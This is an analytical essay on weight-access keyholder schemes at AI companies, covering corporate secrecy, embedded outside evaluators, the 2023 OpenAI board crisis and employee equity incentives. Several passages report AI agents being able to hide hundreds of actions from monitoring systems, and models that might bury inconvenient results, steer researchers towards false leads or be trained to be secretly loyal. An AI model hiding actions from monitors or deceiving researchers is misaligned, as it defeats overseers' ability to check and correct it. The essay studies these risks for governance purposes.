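Keyholders have an easier task than whistleblowers in some ways. A whistleblower has to gather evidence and persuade strangers, usually after the harm has begun. A keyholder hears about the action beforehand and can withhold a share of the approval by doing nothing. But 45% of the employee whistleblowers in the study did not identify themselves, and a keyholder usually can't stay anonymous, because the company can work out who has not responded if it knows who holds the keys and who has responded.

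### What secrecy hides from staff

Employees know only what their company lets them see. According to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*, a Russian news report from July 2025, only selected, vetted employees could discuss OpenAI's o1 model while the company was developing it, and only in parts of the office. A safety researcher working on something else might have known little more about o1 than an outside trustee would.

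This kind of secrecy protects against theft, one of the two dangers that keys are meant to address, but it makes the other harder to guard against. Reuters reported that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own. Some employees complained because they feared that spies could exploit this. Their concern was reasonable, especially now that AI agents can search so much code quickly. But a keyholder deciding whether to use their key would want the same broad access. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights.

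A company could give keyholders wider access than their colleagues have. This would help them judge requests, but it would also make each of them a better target for bribery or coercion.

The leadership's control over information is a bigger problem. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would presumably keep the project small and choose who heard about it. Employees would then know little about the project they most needed to understand. A keyholder might still notice that nobody can explain the request and treat that as a reason to refuse. This works less well at a company where many legitimate projects are also secret, because unexplained requests are common there.

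### Who gains from a quick answer

Answering within minutes matters most when someone needs to stop a model. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity depends on people nearby who understand the alert. An outside trustee who needs a briefing could easily miss the deadline.

Opening a model is different, because a slow keyholder delays honest requests but does not let anything dangerous through. If the jailbreak in the example is real, waiting until noon on Friday might leave a flaw in place for another 12 hours. The company might be able to restrict the affected service in the meantime without opening the weights.

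A leader with a pretext, however, benefits greatly from a quick answer. With a one-hour deadline, the researcher has little time to reach the testing team, and the leader can easily claim that everyone who could explain is asleep. The executives who answered the two OpenAI employees also relied on urgency. An employee hears such arguments every week and may share the deadline. A trustee with no stake in the launch can find it easier to let the deadline pass.

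Emergencies that require opening the weights probably happen, and if keyholders could never respond to one, someone would soon build a bypass. But keyholders are available at night because they are on call, and a company could put outsiders on call too. Employees would need less explanation of the problem, but that advantage again comes from what they know.

### Outsiders with a desk in the building

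Since the autumn of 2026, AI companies have given some outsiders part of the access and information that employees have. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

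METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers and needs approval to publish.

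With this access, METR's staff could probably answer several of the questions in the table about as well as a safety researcher. They would hardly need to know the model's architecture to judge the purpose of a request, but the other exclusions could matter a great deal. In the example, the supposed emergency began with a customer, and METR might not be allowed to see the evidence that the customer had found anything. A leader could also keep a project from METR by describing it as a confidential legal matter.

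OpenAI tried a more restricted arrangement in a pilot from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

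In three weeks, evaluators from METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. So a competent newcomer with access can find weaknesses that the staff have missed. But the public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

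Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The first agreements, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* from November 16, cover the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

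The time limits are also short by an employee's standards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. The outside researchers who had earlier investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

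Apollo has the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work publicly. But according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it can't publish information based on its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

Restrictions on publishing would matter less to a keyholder than to an evaluator, because a keyholder can refuse without publishing anything. Restrictions on whom they can ask would matter more. A keyholder deciding at 11:40 at night would have no time to get the testing team onto an approved list, and if the leadership controls the list, it also decides whom the keyholder can consult. None of the published terms gives an evaluator a say over the weights.

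These arrangements weaken the claim that only employees can have the necessary context, but they also show how much outsiders depend on staff. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received unpublished evidence from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Von Arx makes a similar point about talking to employees: "They help you find your blind spots."

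This suggests that employees should supply the knowledge while outsiders hold the keys. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives were warning people who were free to go ahead anyway. If they had been able to warn an outside keyholder, the answer might have been different. But staff would have to feel safe telling an outsider that their chief executive's story is false, and they may not, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 in a dispute over sharing information with outside collaborators. One advantage of giving an employee a key is that the company must then ask her, whereas an outside keyholder would have to know to consult her.

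### When AI does more of the work

The value of employees' knowledge also depends on how much of the company's work they still do. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. By July, OpenAI had reported a hundredfold increase over six months in the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code. Transformer cites both figures, which are self-reported and measure different things. Neither gives the share of research decisions that people no longer make.

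Staff may not be very good at judging this. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about how its employees use models. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems including its sample size and framing. METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

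Davidson and colleagues argue that employees should keep their influence even after AI has made them replaceable. Today, a chief executive who wants a model retrained to obey him alone needs engineers to do the work, and they can refuse, stall or leave. Once AI agents can do it, he can go ahead without them. A key share would still give employees influence, because it doesn't depend on their usefulness as programmers.

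So automation makes a formal key more valuable to employees and to anyone relying on them as a check. Employees can bargain for keys while the company still needs their work, but will have much less to offer afterwards.

The other effect is that staff understand less of what they approve. Models increasingly help to build and monitor their successors, and Transformer describes how a model could bury inconvenient results or steer researchers towards false leads. Even an employee on site may learn about an experiment mainly from an AI-written summary. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

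At a company where agents propose and schedule most tests, the safety researcher would learn almost nothing by calling the testing team about the 11:40 request. The agents run far more tests than the team can follow, so the team might not have heard of 50% of honest requests, up from 5% before. If nobody on the team has heard of this one, the odds of a pretext are multiplied by only 80/50, or 1.6, and the chance of a pretext goes from 0.5% to 0.8%.

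An employee keyholder could ask an AI system to investigate for her. But if the system belongs to the company, the leadership may control what it can see and, in the worst case, may have trained it to be loyal to them. An outside keyholder would have much the same problem, but might be able to use another developer's model if the company gave it access to the evidence.

Automation therefore strengthens the case for requiring someone's consent, but it reduces employees' advantage over outsiders in deciding whether to give it. Some of that advantage should last longer. A researcher who has worked with a chief executive for five years may notice that he is bypassing people he normally consults, even if she doesn't understand the model's code.

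## What does the 2023 OpenAI employee letter show about loyalty?

An employee who sees through a false request still has to be willing to refuse it. In the best-known case of AI company staff choosing between their chief executive and the people overseeing him, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. This looks like a strong argument against giving employees keys, though how strong depends on why they signed. Some of the best evidence about their reasons emerged only in 2025 and 2026, when several of the people involved testified under oath.

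### Five days in November

OpenAI's board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company. Metz (2023) notes in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that the board could remove the chief executive without consulting the largest investors, and on Friday, November 17, it did so. The directors announced that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not been "consistently candid" with them, which had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

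Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then blamed "a breakdown in communication" and ruled out malfeasance or any cause related to the company's finances, safety or security, according to a leaked memo quoted in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023).

*Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* (South China Morning Post) reports that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring them back. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft soon announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman for a new AI unit. Employees reportedly refused to attend a company meeting with Shear (Carter, 2023, *OpenAI staff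 are putting their visas at risk*).

The letter became public on Monday, November 20. The signatories told the directors that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman return. According to Mobile World Live, they also wanted Brockman back, and Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as independent directors. If the board refused, they might leave for Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. The threat was slightly hedged. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes them as writing that they "may choose to resign", but The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that they also wrote that they would leave "imminently".

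Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter. He was one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman three days earlier, so he was threatening to quit over a decision he had helped make. He posted that he deeply regretted his part in it.

The other three directors held out through Monday. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told The Irish Times that they were prepared to test whether employees would really leave. But on the evening of November 21, San Francisco time, OpenAI announced that it had agreed in principle to reinstate Altman. Some accounts date this to Wednesday the 22nd because the announcement appeared at about 1 a.m. Eastern time, according to TechTarget's *Altman to return after OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus*. The company made the reinstatement official on November 29.

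The staff got most of what they wanted. Sutskever and two outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board, and Taylor became its chairman. But Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, which they had initially tried to keep, and Altman accepted an independent investigation, as Semafor reported.

### From 505 signatures to 747

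News reports give at least seven totals for the letter. Most of the differences arise because people kept signing throughout Monday while journalists were writing:

- 505 of 700 employees is the earliest count. Tech Monitor (2023) took it from a post by the journalist Kara Swisher. At 11:39 a.m. Eastern time, Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, still had "over 500".
- About 600 of roughly 770 is the figure that Vance, Ludlow and Savov, in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*, gave during the day.
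- About 650, and then 730, come from two OpenAI employees whose posts The Decoder (2023) cited.
- 737 of 770 appears in Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, without a time.
- 738 of around 770 had signed by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*.
- 747 of 770 is The Irish Times' figure for the end of Monday.

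The estimate of the workforce also rose, from about 700 in the earliest reports to about 770. Out of 770 employees, the share who had signed grew from 66% to 97%, leaving 23 who had not.

Some of the last 242 signatories may have given in to pressure, but many were probably missing from the early list because they were asleep or had not yet heard about the letter. It was 8:39 in the morning in San Francisco when Shontell published her story.

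### The share sale, the job offer and the visas

Many employees were about to make a lot of money by selling their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Shontell reported that the offer was due to end at the beginning of December. Thrive had not yet sent the money and was going ahead on the assumption that Altman would return. Employees therefore had a financial reason to want him back, whether or not they admired him.

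The price in the tender offer was also much higher than any the employees could have counted on before. The company's previous valuation was $29 billion, according to the journalist Kyle Wiggers. Shares worth $1 million in the tender would have been worth about $340,000 at that valuation. If the company had collapsed, they might have been worth nothing, and some investors were already considering writing their holdings down to zero.

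Some employees later gave money as a reason for signing. *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, Sohail's summary of a Business Insider story, reports that one employee thought Altman was not the best chief executive but pointed out that millions of dollars and equity were at stake. It puts a typical equity package at $2 million over four years. These comments are anonymous and come from only a few people. Nobody appears to have published the most useful comparison, between employees who had a lot of stock to sell and recent hires who had little or none. Since 97% of the company signed, many of those recent hires must have signed too, so the share sale is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

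Microsoft's promise of jobs made signing the letter less risky, but few employees seem to have wanted to work there. Former and current employees told Business Insider that the threat to leave was a bluff, and one called Microsoft the slowest of the major companies. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them for the equity they would lose. Another thought that staff would have gone to Microsoft but left for smaller AI companies as soon as they could.

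The board only needed to believe that employees might leave for Microsoft, even if it doubted that they wanted to work there. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, argues that Nadella forced the directors to act by guaranteeing everyone a job. Other companies were recruiting too. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

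The signatures of employees on visas are harder to interpret. An employee whose right to stay in the United States depends on their job has a reason not to threaten to quit. Yet Reiichiro Nakano, who was on an H-1B work visa and applying for permanent residence, wrote that he and many colleagues in a similar situation had signed. Boris Power, the head of applied research, said he would lose his research visa if he resigned, and added, "These are details — onwards with the mission!" Carter takes this as a sign of how much loyalty Altman inspired.

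That may be right for Power. But an employee on a visa would also have been in trouble if OpenAI had collapsed, and may have thought signing was the best way to prevent that. Nakano wrote that he was confident "we will be taken care of", so he seems to have been relying at least partly on Microsoft's offer. Visa dependence did not stop people from joining the revolt, but we can't tell whether it made them more or less willing.

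### Signing for someone they did not trust

Many staff clearly liked Altman. Before the letter came out, many of them posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and he replied to several with heart emojis. But two of the most senior signatories had serious complaints about him.

Murati signed the letter. In video testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, she said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

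Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and he compiled 52 pages of evidence at the board's request. He told the court that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying" and had pitted executives against one another (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He said he signed the employee letter to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). "I felt like I put my life into it," he testified (WIRED, *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*). He did not say that he had changed his mind about Altman by the time he signed.

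This account calls for some caution because Sutskever gave it two and a half years later, when he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI. He had said in an October 2025 deposition that he was not worried about losing his equity during the crisis, but this can't be checked. However, he also told a jury that the chief executive was a liar, which he would have been unlikely to do if he only wanted to protect the value of his shares.

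Sutskever is the closest example here of an employee keyholder from the safety staff. He helped lead the team working on the safety of future models, knew Altman well, and had a formal vote. He voted to remove Altman, then reversed himself within three days. No report suggests that anyone threatened to dismiss him. Colleagues had put increasing pressure on him over the weekend, according to The Irish Times, and he could see the company collapsing. He had also badly misjudged those colleagues, and said in the deposition that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal.

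Many other signatories probably shared his fear for the company. They wrote to the directors that the board's handling of Altman's dismissal had "jeopardized all of this work". The board did little to reassure them. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner reportedly replied that this would be consistent with the nonprofit's mission. Sutskever recalled a remark to that effect in his deposition.

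Toner had a defensible point, because the board's legal duty was to the mission and not to the company's survival. But employees who heard about the remark could reasonably conclude that the board might let their employer fail. (The directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though most staff probably did not know this when they signed.)

Each new signature also made it more likely that most employees would leave if the board stayed. An employee who distrusted Altman but wanted OpenAI to survive therefore had more reason to sign when the letter had 700 names than when it had 100. This is a problem for employee keyholding, because a chief executive whom the keyholders dislike might still get their consent by convincing them that refusing would ruin the company.

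### What staff did not know

The employees had to choose sides without seeing the case against Altman. Sutskever had sent his 52 pages only to the independent directors, by disappearing email, because he worried the document would leak. In November 2023 the staff had one sentence about candour and a memo in which Lightcap ruled out most of what might have alarmed them. Toner gave a fuller reason in her 2026 testimony, describing "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than a single cause.

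Sutskever himself testified that his fellow directors rushed the dismissal, lacked experience and relied on poor legal advice. Nadella, whose company had a great deal of money at stake, told the court that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour.

Some more staff might have backed the board if it had explained itself. A week after Altman's return, several employees were asking about jobs at rival companies, and a senior employee told Semafor that "things still feel shaky". But the same person said that staff were happy to have Altman back, while admitting that they were "still in the dark about a lot of things". That employee, at least, did not need an explanation to support him.

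The dispute does not seem to have been about whether a model was dangerous. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that risks from OpenAI's technology were not the reason the board acted, and that directors never received a letter that researchers had reportedly written about a breakthrough called Q*. So the signatories were not knowingly overruling a safety warning, and the episode is weak evidence of how they would have responded to one.

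Some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign. This is easy to believe, because the letter listed signatories by name, senior executives including Murati and Lightcap had signed, and by Monday afternoon only a small minority had not. If Altman came back, he and his allies could see who had not supported him. The people who did not sign seem to have said little in public about why, so it is unclear how many supported the board and how many had other reasons, such as being on holiday.

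Accounts differ on who drafted the letter. Shontell wrote that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped. She did not name the firm or her source, and no other outlet appears to have confirmed the claim. Business Insider reported that the letter was drafted by longtime employees with the most influence and the most money at stake. Both accounts could be true. If an investor did help, the letter was less spontaneous than it looked, but hundreds of people still chose to sign it.

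Fear that the company would collapse is the best-supported of these explanations. It can explain why people who distrusted Altman signed, as well as those who admired him. Many employees had a personal reason to fear a collapse because of the share sale, and since the board stayed silent, they had little reason to accept that risk. Affection for Altman and pressure from colleagues surely added signatures, but there is no good way to estimate how many.

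### Five names out of 770

Suppose that OpenAI had used a 3-of-5 scheme in 2023 and had drawn the five keyholders at random from its staff. Maginative's count of 737 signatories leaves 33 people who had not signed. The chance that the first keyholder is a signatory is 737/770, the chance that the second is one too is 736/769, and so on:

737/770 × 736/769 × 735/768 × 734/767 × 733/766 ≈ 0.80

So there is about a 20% chance that the panel includes even one person who did not sign.

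One such person could not block anything, because blocking a 3-of-5 scheme takes three refusals. Of the roughly 2.23 trillion ways to choose five people from 770, about 1.51 billion include at least three of the 33. That is about 0.07%, or roughly one panel in 1,500.

These figures depend heavily on when one counts the signatures. The chance of three non-signatories falls to about 0.02% with the final total of 747, from about 23% with the 505 names early on Monday. Few employees can have learned much about Altman's honesty between that morning and late afternoon, so the drop from 23% to less than 0.1% must mostly reflect people hearing about the letter or seeing that their colleagues had signed it.

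The 0.07% figure is a poor estimate of the chance that employee keyholders would block a real abuse, because it assumes that everyone who signed would approve whatever Altman asked for. Employees could want a dismissed chief executive back without being willing to help him misuse a model. The board had made a vague accusation against Altman and shown no evidence. A keyholder would be judging a specific request, such as one for a copy of a model without guardrails, and might find it obviously improper. Murati and Sutskever, who signed despite their doubts about Altman's honesty, could well have refused such a request.

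In 2023, staff who stayed loyal to the board also risked losing the company, whereas a keyholder's refusal to open a model would usually leave the business running as before. Staff signed the letter publicly. A keyholder whose vote stayed secret would have less to fear from colleagues, although secrecy is hard to arrange when only five people vote.

No sensible person would choose keyholders by drawing names at random from the whole staff with no other checks. A chief executive could do worse than a random draw by choosing his friends, while a board could improve on it by looking for people who had disagreed with management before. The board might look among the safety staff, but nobody seems to have published how many of them signed the letter. Only 23 employees had not signed by the end of Monday, so there can't have been many holdouts on any team.

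### A board that needed its staff

For five days, OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to appoint a new chief executive, but they could not make 770 people work for him.

The employees had help in defeating the board. Investors were exploring legal action, and Microsoft offered the staff jobs, which made their threat to leave more convincing. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues also discussed 14 candidates for the new board and vetoed at least two, though he described this as making suggestions. But if the employees had not threatened to leave, Microsoft would have hired Altman, Brockman and perhaps a few of their colleagues, and the directors could probably have kept control of a working company.

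The episode therefore supports the claim that staff can defeat a formal overseer when their interests and sympathies are with management, even if many of them doubt the person they are defending. It does not support the broader claim that employees will do whatever their chief executive wants.

Semafor reported that OpenAI locked its researchers' laptops during the crisis for fear that staff might copy its code or other intellectual property. There is no evidence that anyone planned to. But if three of five employees had been able to release the weights, the people best placed to take them to Microsoft would have included supporters of the chief executive the board had just removed. A scheme that lets employees release weights without anyone else's approval could help a dismissed leader regain access to the model.

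Leaving employees out as keyholders would not solve the problem either. Even if five outside trustees held all the keys, a chief executive whose request they refused might persuade his staff that the refusal was about to ruin the company. The staff could then threaten to resign unless the trustees gave way, as OpenAI's employees did with the board in 2023.

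## How would equity and career prospects affect a keyholder's vote?

Many of the people who signed the 2023 letter were weeks away from selling shares. The shares have since become far more valuable, and Anthropic's staff now own stock that trades on a public exchange. A keyholder with most of her savings in her employer's stock would have a financial reason to approve what the company's leaders ask for. The strength of that reason depends on which shares she already owns, which she would lose if the company dismissed her, and when she can sell.

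### How shares tie staff to a company

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity. This may be restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares, or options, which give the employee the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Either kind usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* describes a typical four-year schedule at technology companies, in which the first quarter vests at 12 months and the rest follows in instalments. Someone who leaves after two years loses half the award.

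OpenAI no longer makes new staff wait for their first instalment of equity. It cut the wait from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end the wait entirely, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The aim was to let new employees "take risks without fear of being let go" before they had any equity, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). OpenAI was presumably thinking of ambitious projects, not of employees who refuse the chief executive's requests, but the change assumes that people are more cautious when dismissal would cost them shares. It also helps only in the first year, after which someone on an even four-year schedule would still have three quarters of her award unvested.

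OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $6 billion for the year. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, reports that the company spent $2.6 billion on stock-based pay in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A few very large awards could have raised the 2025 average well above what a typical engineer received.

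OpenAI is still private, so its staff can generally sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. By June 2026, it had completed at least eight such sales in five years, which paid employees more than $9 billion (Wilson, 2026, *AI liquidity*). In another, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion (Mint, *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*). Investors have since valued the company at a reported $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It may go public in 2027.

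Each sale of shares makes a keyholder somewhat more independent, because cash doesn't fall with the share price. But the company sets the terms. Anthropic, then private, limited its May 2025 buyback to people with at least two years' service, who could sell up to 20% of their shares and no more than $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Staff at a private company therefore depend on its leaders for a chance to sell the shares they already own and for the job that lets the rest vest.

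### Anthropic after its flotation

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially filed for a public listing. Its shares, sold at $83, began trading on November 19 and closed that day at $97.17. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91 a share, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards.

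CNBC estimated that at $83 a share, the employees' combined stake was worth about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 workers, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million, up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and about 5,100 hold more than $1 million. If Hill is right, the typical employee has something like $10 million, well below the average. The research firm Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million each, but it counts only vested equity, while Hill appears to count all of it. Both firms rely on models because the filing does not disclose individual holdings.

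Vesting matters for keyholders because many of Anthropic's staff are new and could lose unvested equity if dismissed. The company had about 940 workers at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of its September 2026 workforce had joined in the previous 21 months. If their awards vest evenly over four years, they own at most 44% of their initial grants. The vested share was higher across the whole company, at $73 billion of the $119 billion gain on options, probably because early employees hold so many of the cheapest ones. A randomly chosen employee is therefore likely to have more at risk from dismissal, relative to what she owns, than the company-wide figures suggest.

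Employees may have to wait to sell some of their shares even after they vest. A lock-up agreement stops insiders from selling for a time after a company goes public, usually three to six months. Anthropic's terms are looser. Staff other than the founders could sell a tenth of their shares as soon as trading began, and they may sell as much as 35% more after the company reports its 2026 results, according to IBTimes Australia. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which takes its schedule from the prospectus, also lists smaller releases on the 27th, 48th, 62nd and 76th days, and more around each quarterly report in 2027. The seven founders must hold most of their shares until the company reports its third-quarter results for 2027 or for 365 days, whichever is shorter.

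In the first weeks after the listing, a keyholder's vested wealth would still rise and fall with the share price. By the end of 2027, she could have sold all her vested shares and invested the money elsewhere. But she could not legally sell them just before a difficult vote, because US law forbids trading on important information that investors lack, and a keyholder who is about to block a major launch has such information.

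### What a refusal would cost

In an invented example, a keyholder still owns $4 million in vested shares and has another $3 million in unvested shares. The chief executive asks her to consent to an action she thinks is improper. She estimates that refusing would carry a 25% risk of dismissal and that blocking the action would cut the share price by 5%.

| Expected loss from refusing | If her refusal decides the outcome | If enough others consent anyway |
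|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares lost through dismissal (25% of $3 million) | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Price fall on vested shares (5% of $4 million) | $200,000 | $0 |
| Price fall on unvested shares she keeps (5% of $3 million, in 75% of cases) | $112,500 | $0 |
| Total | $1,062,500 | $750,000 |

If a keyholder's refusal blocks the action, it costs her about $1.06 million on average. If the action goes ahead despite her refusal, the share price doesn't fall, but she still risks dismissal because the chief executive knows that she refused. If the others' refusals are enough to block the action, the share price falls however she votes, so refusing again adds only the risk of dismissal.

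Under a 3-of-5 rule, she decides the outcome only when exactly two of the other four keyholders refuse. If each of them independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that exactly two do is 6 × 0.2² × 0.8², or about 15%. The possible fall in share price then adds only about $48,000 to her expected cost of roughly $800,000. Nearly all of that cost comes from the risk of dismissal, which the leadership controls far more than it controls the share price.

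A 5% fall is also a rather pessimistic assumption for many requests. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at its first close, counting employees' options and restricted shares, so a 5% fall would erase almost $90 billion. Blocking an important product might do that, but refusing to open a model for the chief executive's private use probably would not, because investors would not have been counting on that use and might never hear of it. In an attempted capture, the threat to the keyholder's job would matter much more than the share price.

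Now take a keyholder whose employer pays her only in cash. She earns $1 million a year and would need six months to find another job that pays as well. With the same 25% risk of dismissal, refusing costs her $125,000 on average, and the share price is irrelevant to her. (The first keyholder would lose some salary too, which the $1.06 million leaves out.)

Cash pay can also tie someone to an employer if nobody else would pay as much. If the second keyholder's next job paid $400,000 less a year, and she would otherwise have stayed for four more years, dismissal would cost her $1.6 million and the expected cost of refusing would be $400,000. The financial pressure on a keyholder depends on how much she would lose on dismissal and could not get elsewhere. A rival company might replace some of her unvested shares to recruit her, but it would be unlikely to match the most valuable old options.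 Options that Anthropic granted through 2023 let staff buy shares for an average of 52 cents each.

Changing how keyholders are paid could reduce how much money they would lose by refusing, but a company would also have to address the risk that they would be fired for it.

### The agreements OpenAI asked leavers to sign

In the example, the keyholder keeps her $4 million in vested shares even if the company dismisses her. Until 2024, OpenAI's staff could not be sure of keeping theirs. Piper (2024) reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity.

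Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. The *New York Times* put the equity he stood to lose by refusing at about $1.7 million, and he said it made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

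After Piper's story, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and thought it should never have been in the documents. Piper then published more company documents with such provisions, including some that Altman had signed. The documents also allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from share sales, so people who left could have kept their shares but been unable to sell them. Later that month the company released most former staff from the promise not to criticise it. It also told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his.

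If an agreement like this applied to the invented keyholder, and she refused to sign it after being dismissed, she would lose all $7 million. Her expected cost of refusing the chief executive would rise from $1.06 million to about $2.01 million. She could keep the $4 million by signing, but then she could not tell the public what he had asked her to approve. US law does protect some reports to regulators despite such promises. Having to ask for her consent would deter a leader much less if he could buy the silence of anyone who refused.

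Kokotajlo's decision shows that someone can value the freedom to speak above most of his family's wealth, but one case can't show how common such people are. Even after leaders drop a threat like this, staff may wonder whether it could return in another form. A public listing gives them some protection, since former employees can sell their shares through any broker, without the company's help, once their lock-up ends.

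### Few employers and a confidential reason for leaving

Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so a safety researcher whose work requires access to those models has few places to go. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research hire similar people but can't offer comparable equity. But the companies compete hard for staff. OpenAI and xAI both shortened the wait for equity in 2025, and a dismissed researcher with a strong record would probably find well-paid work fairly quickly, though it might not be in safety.

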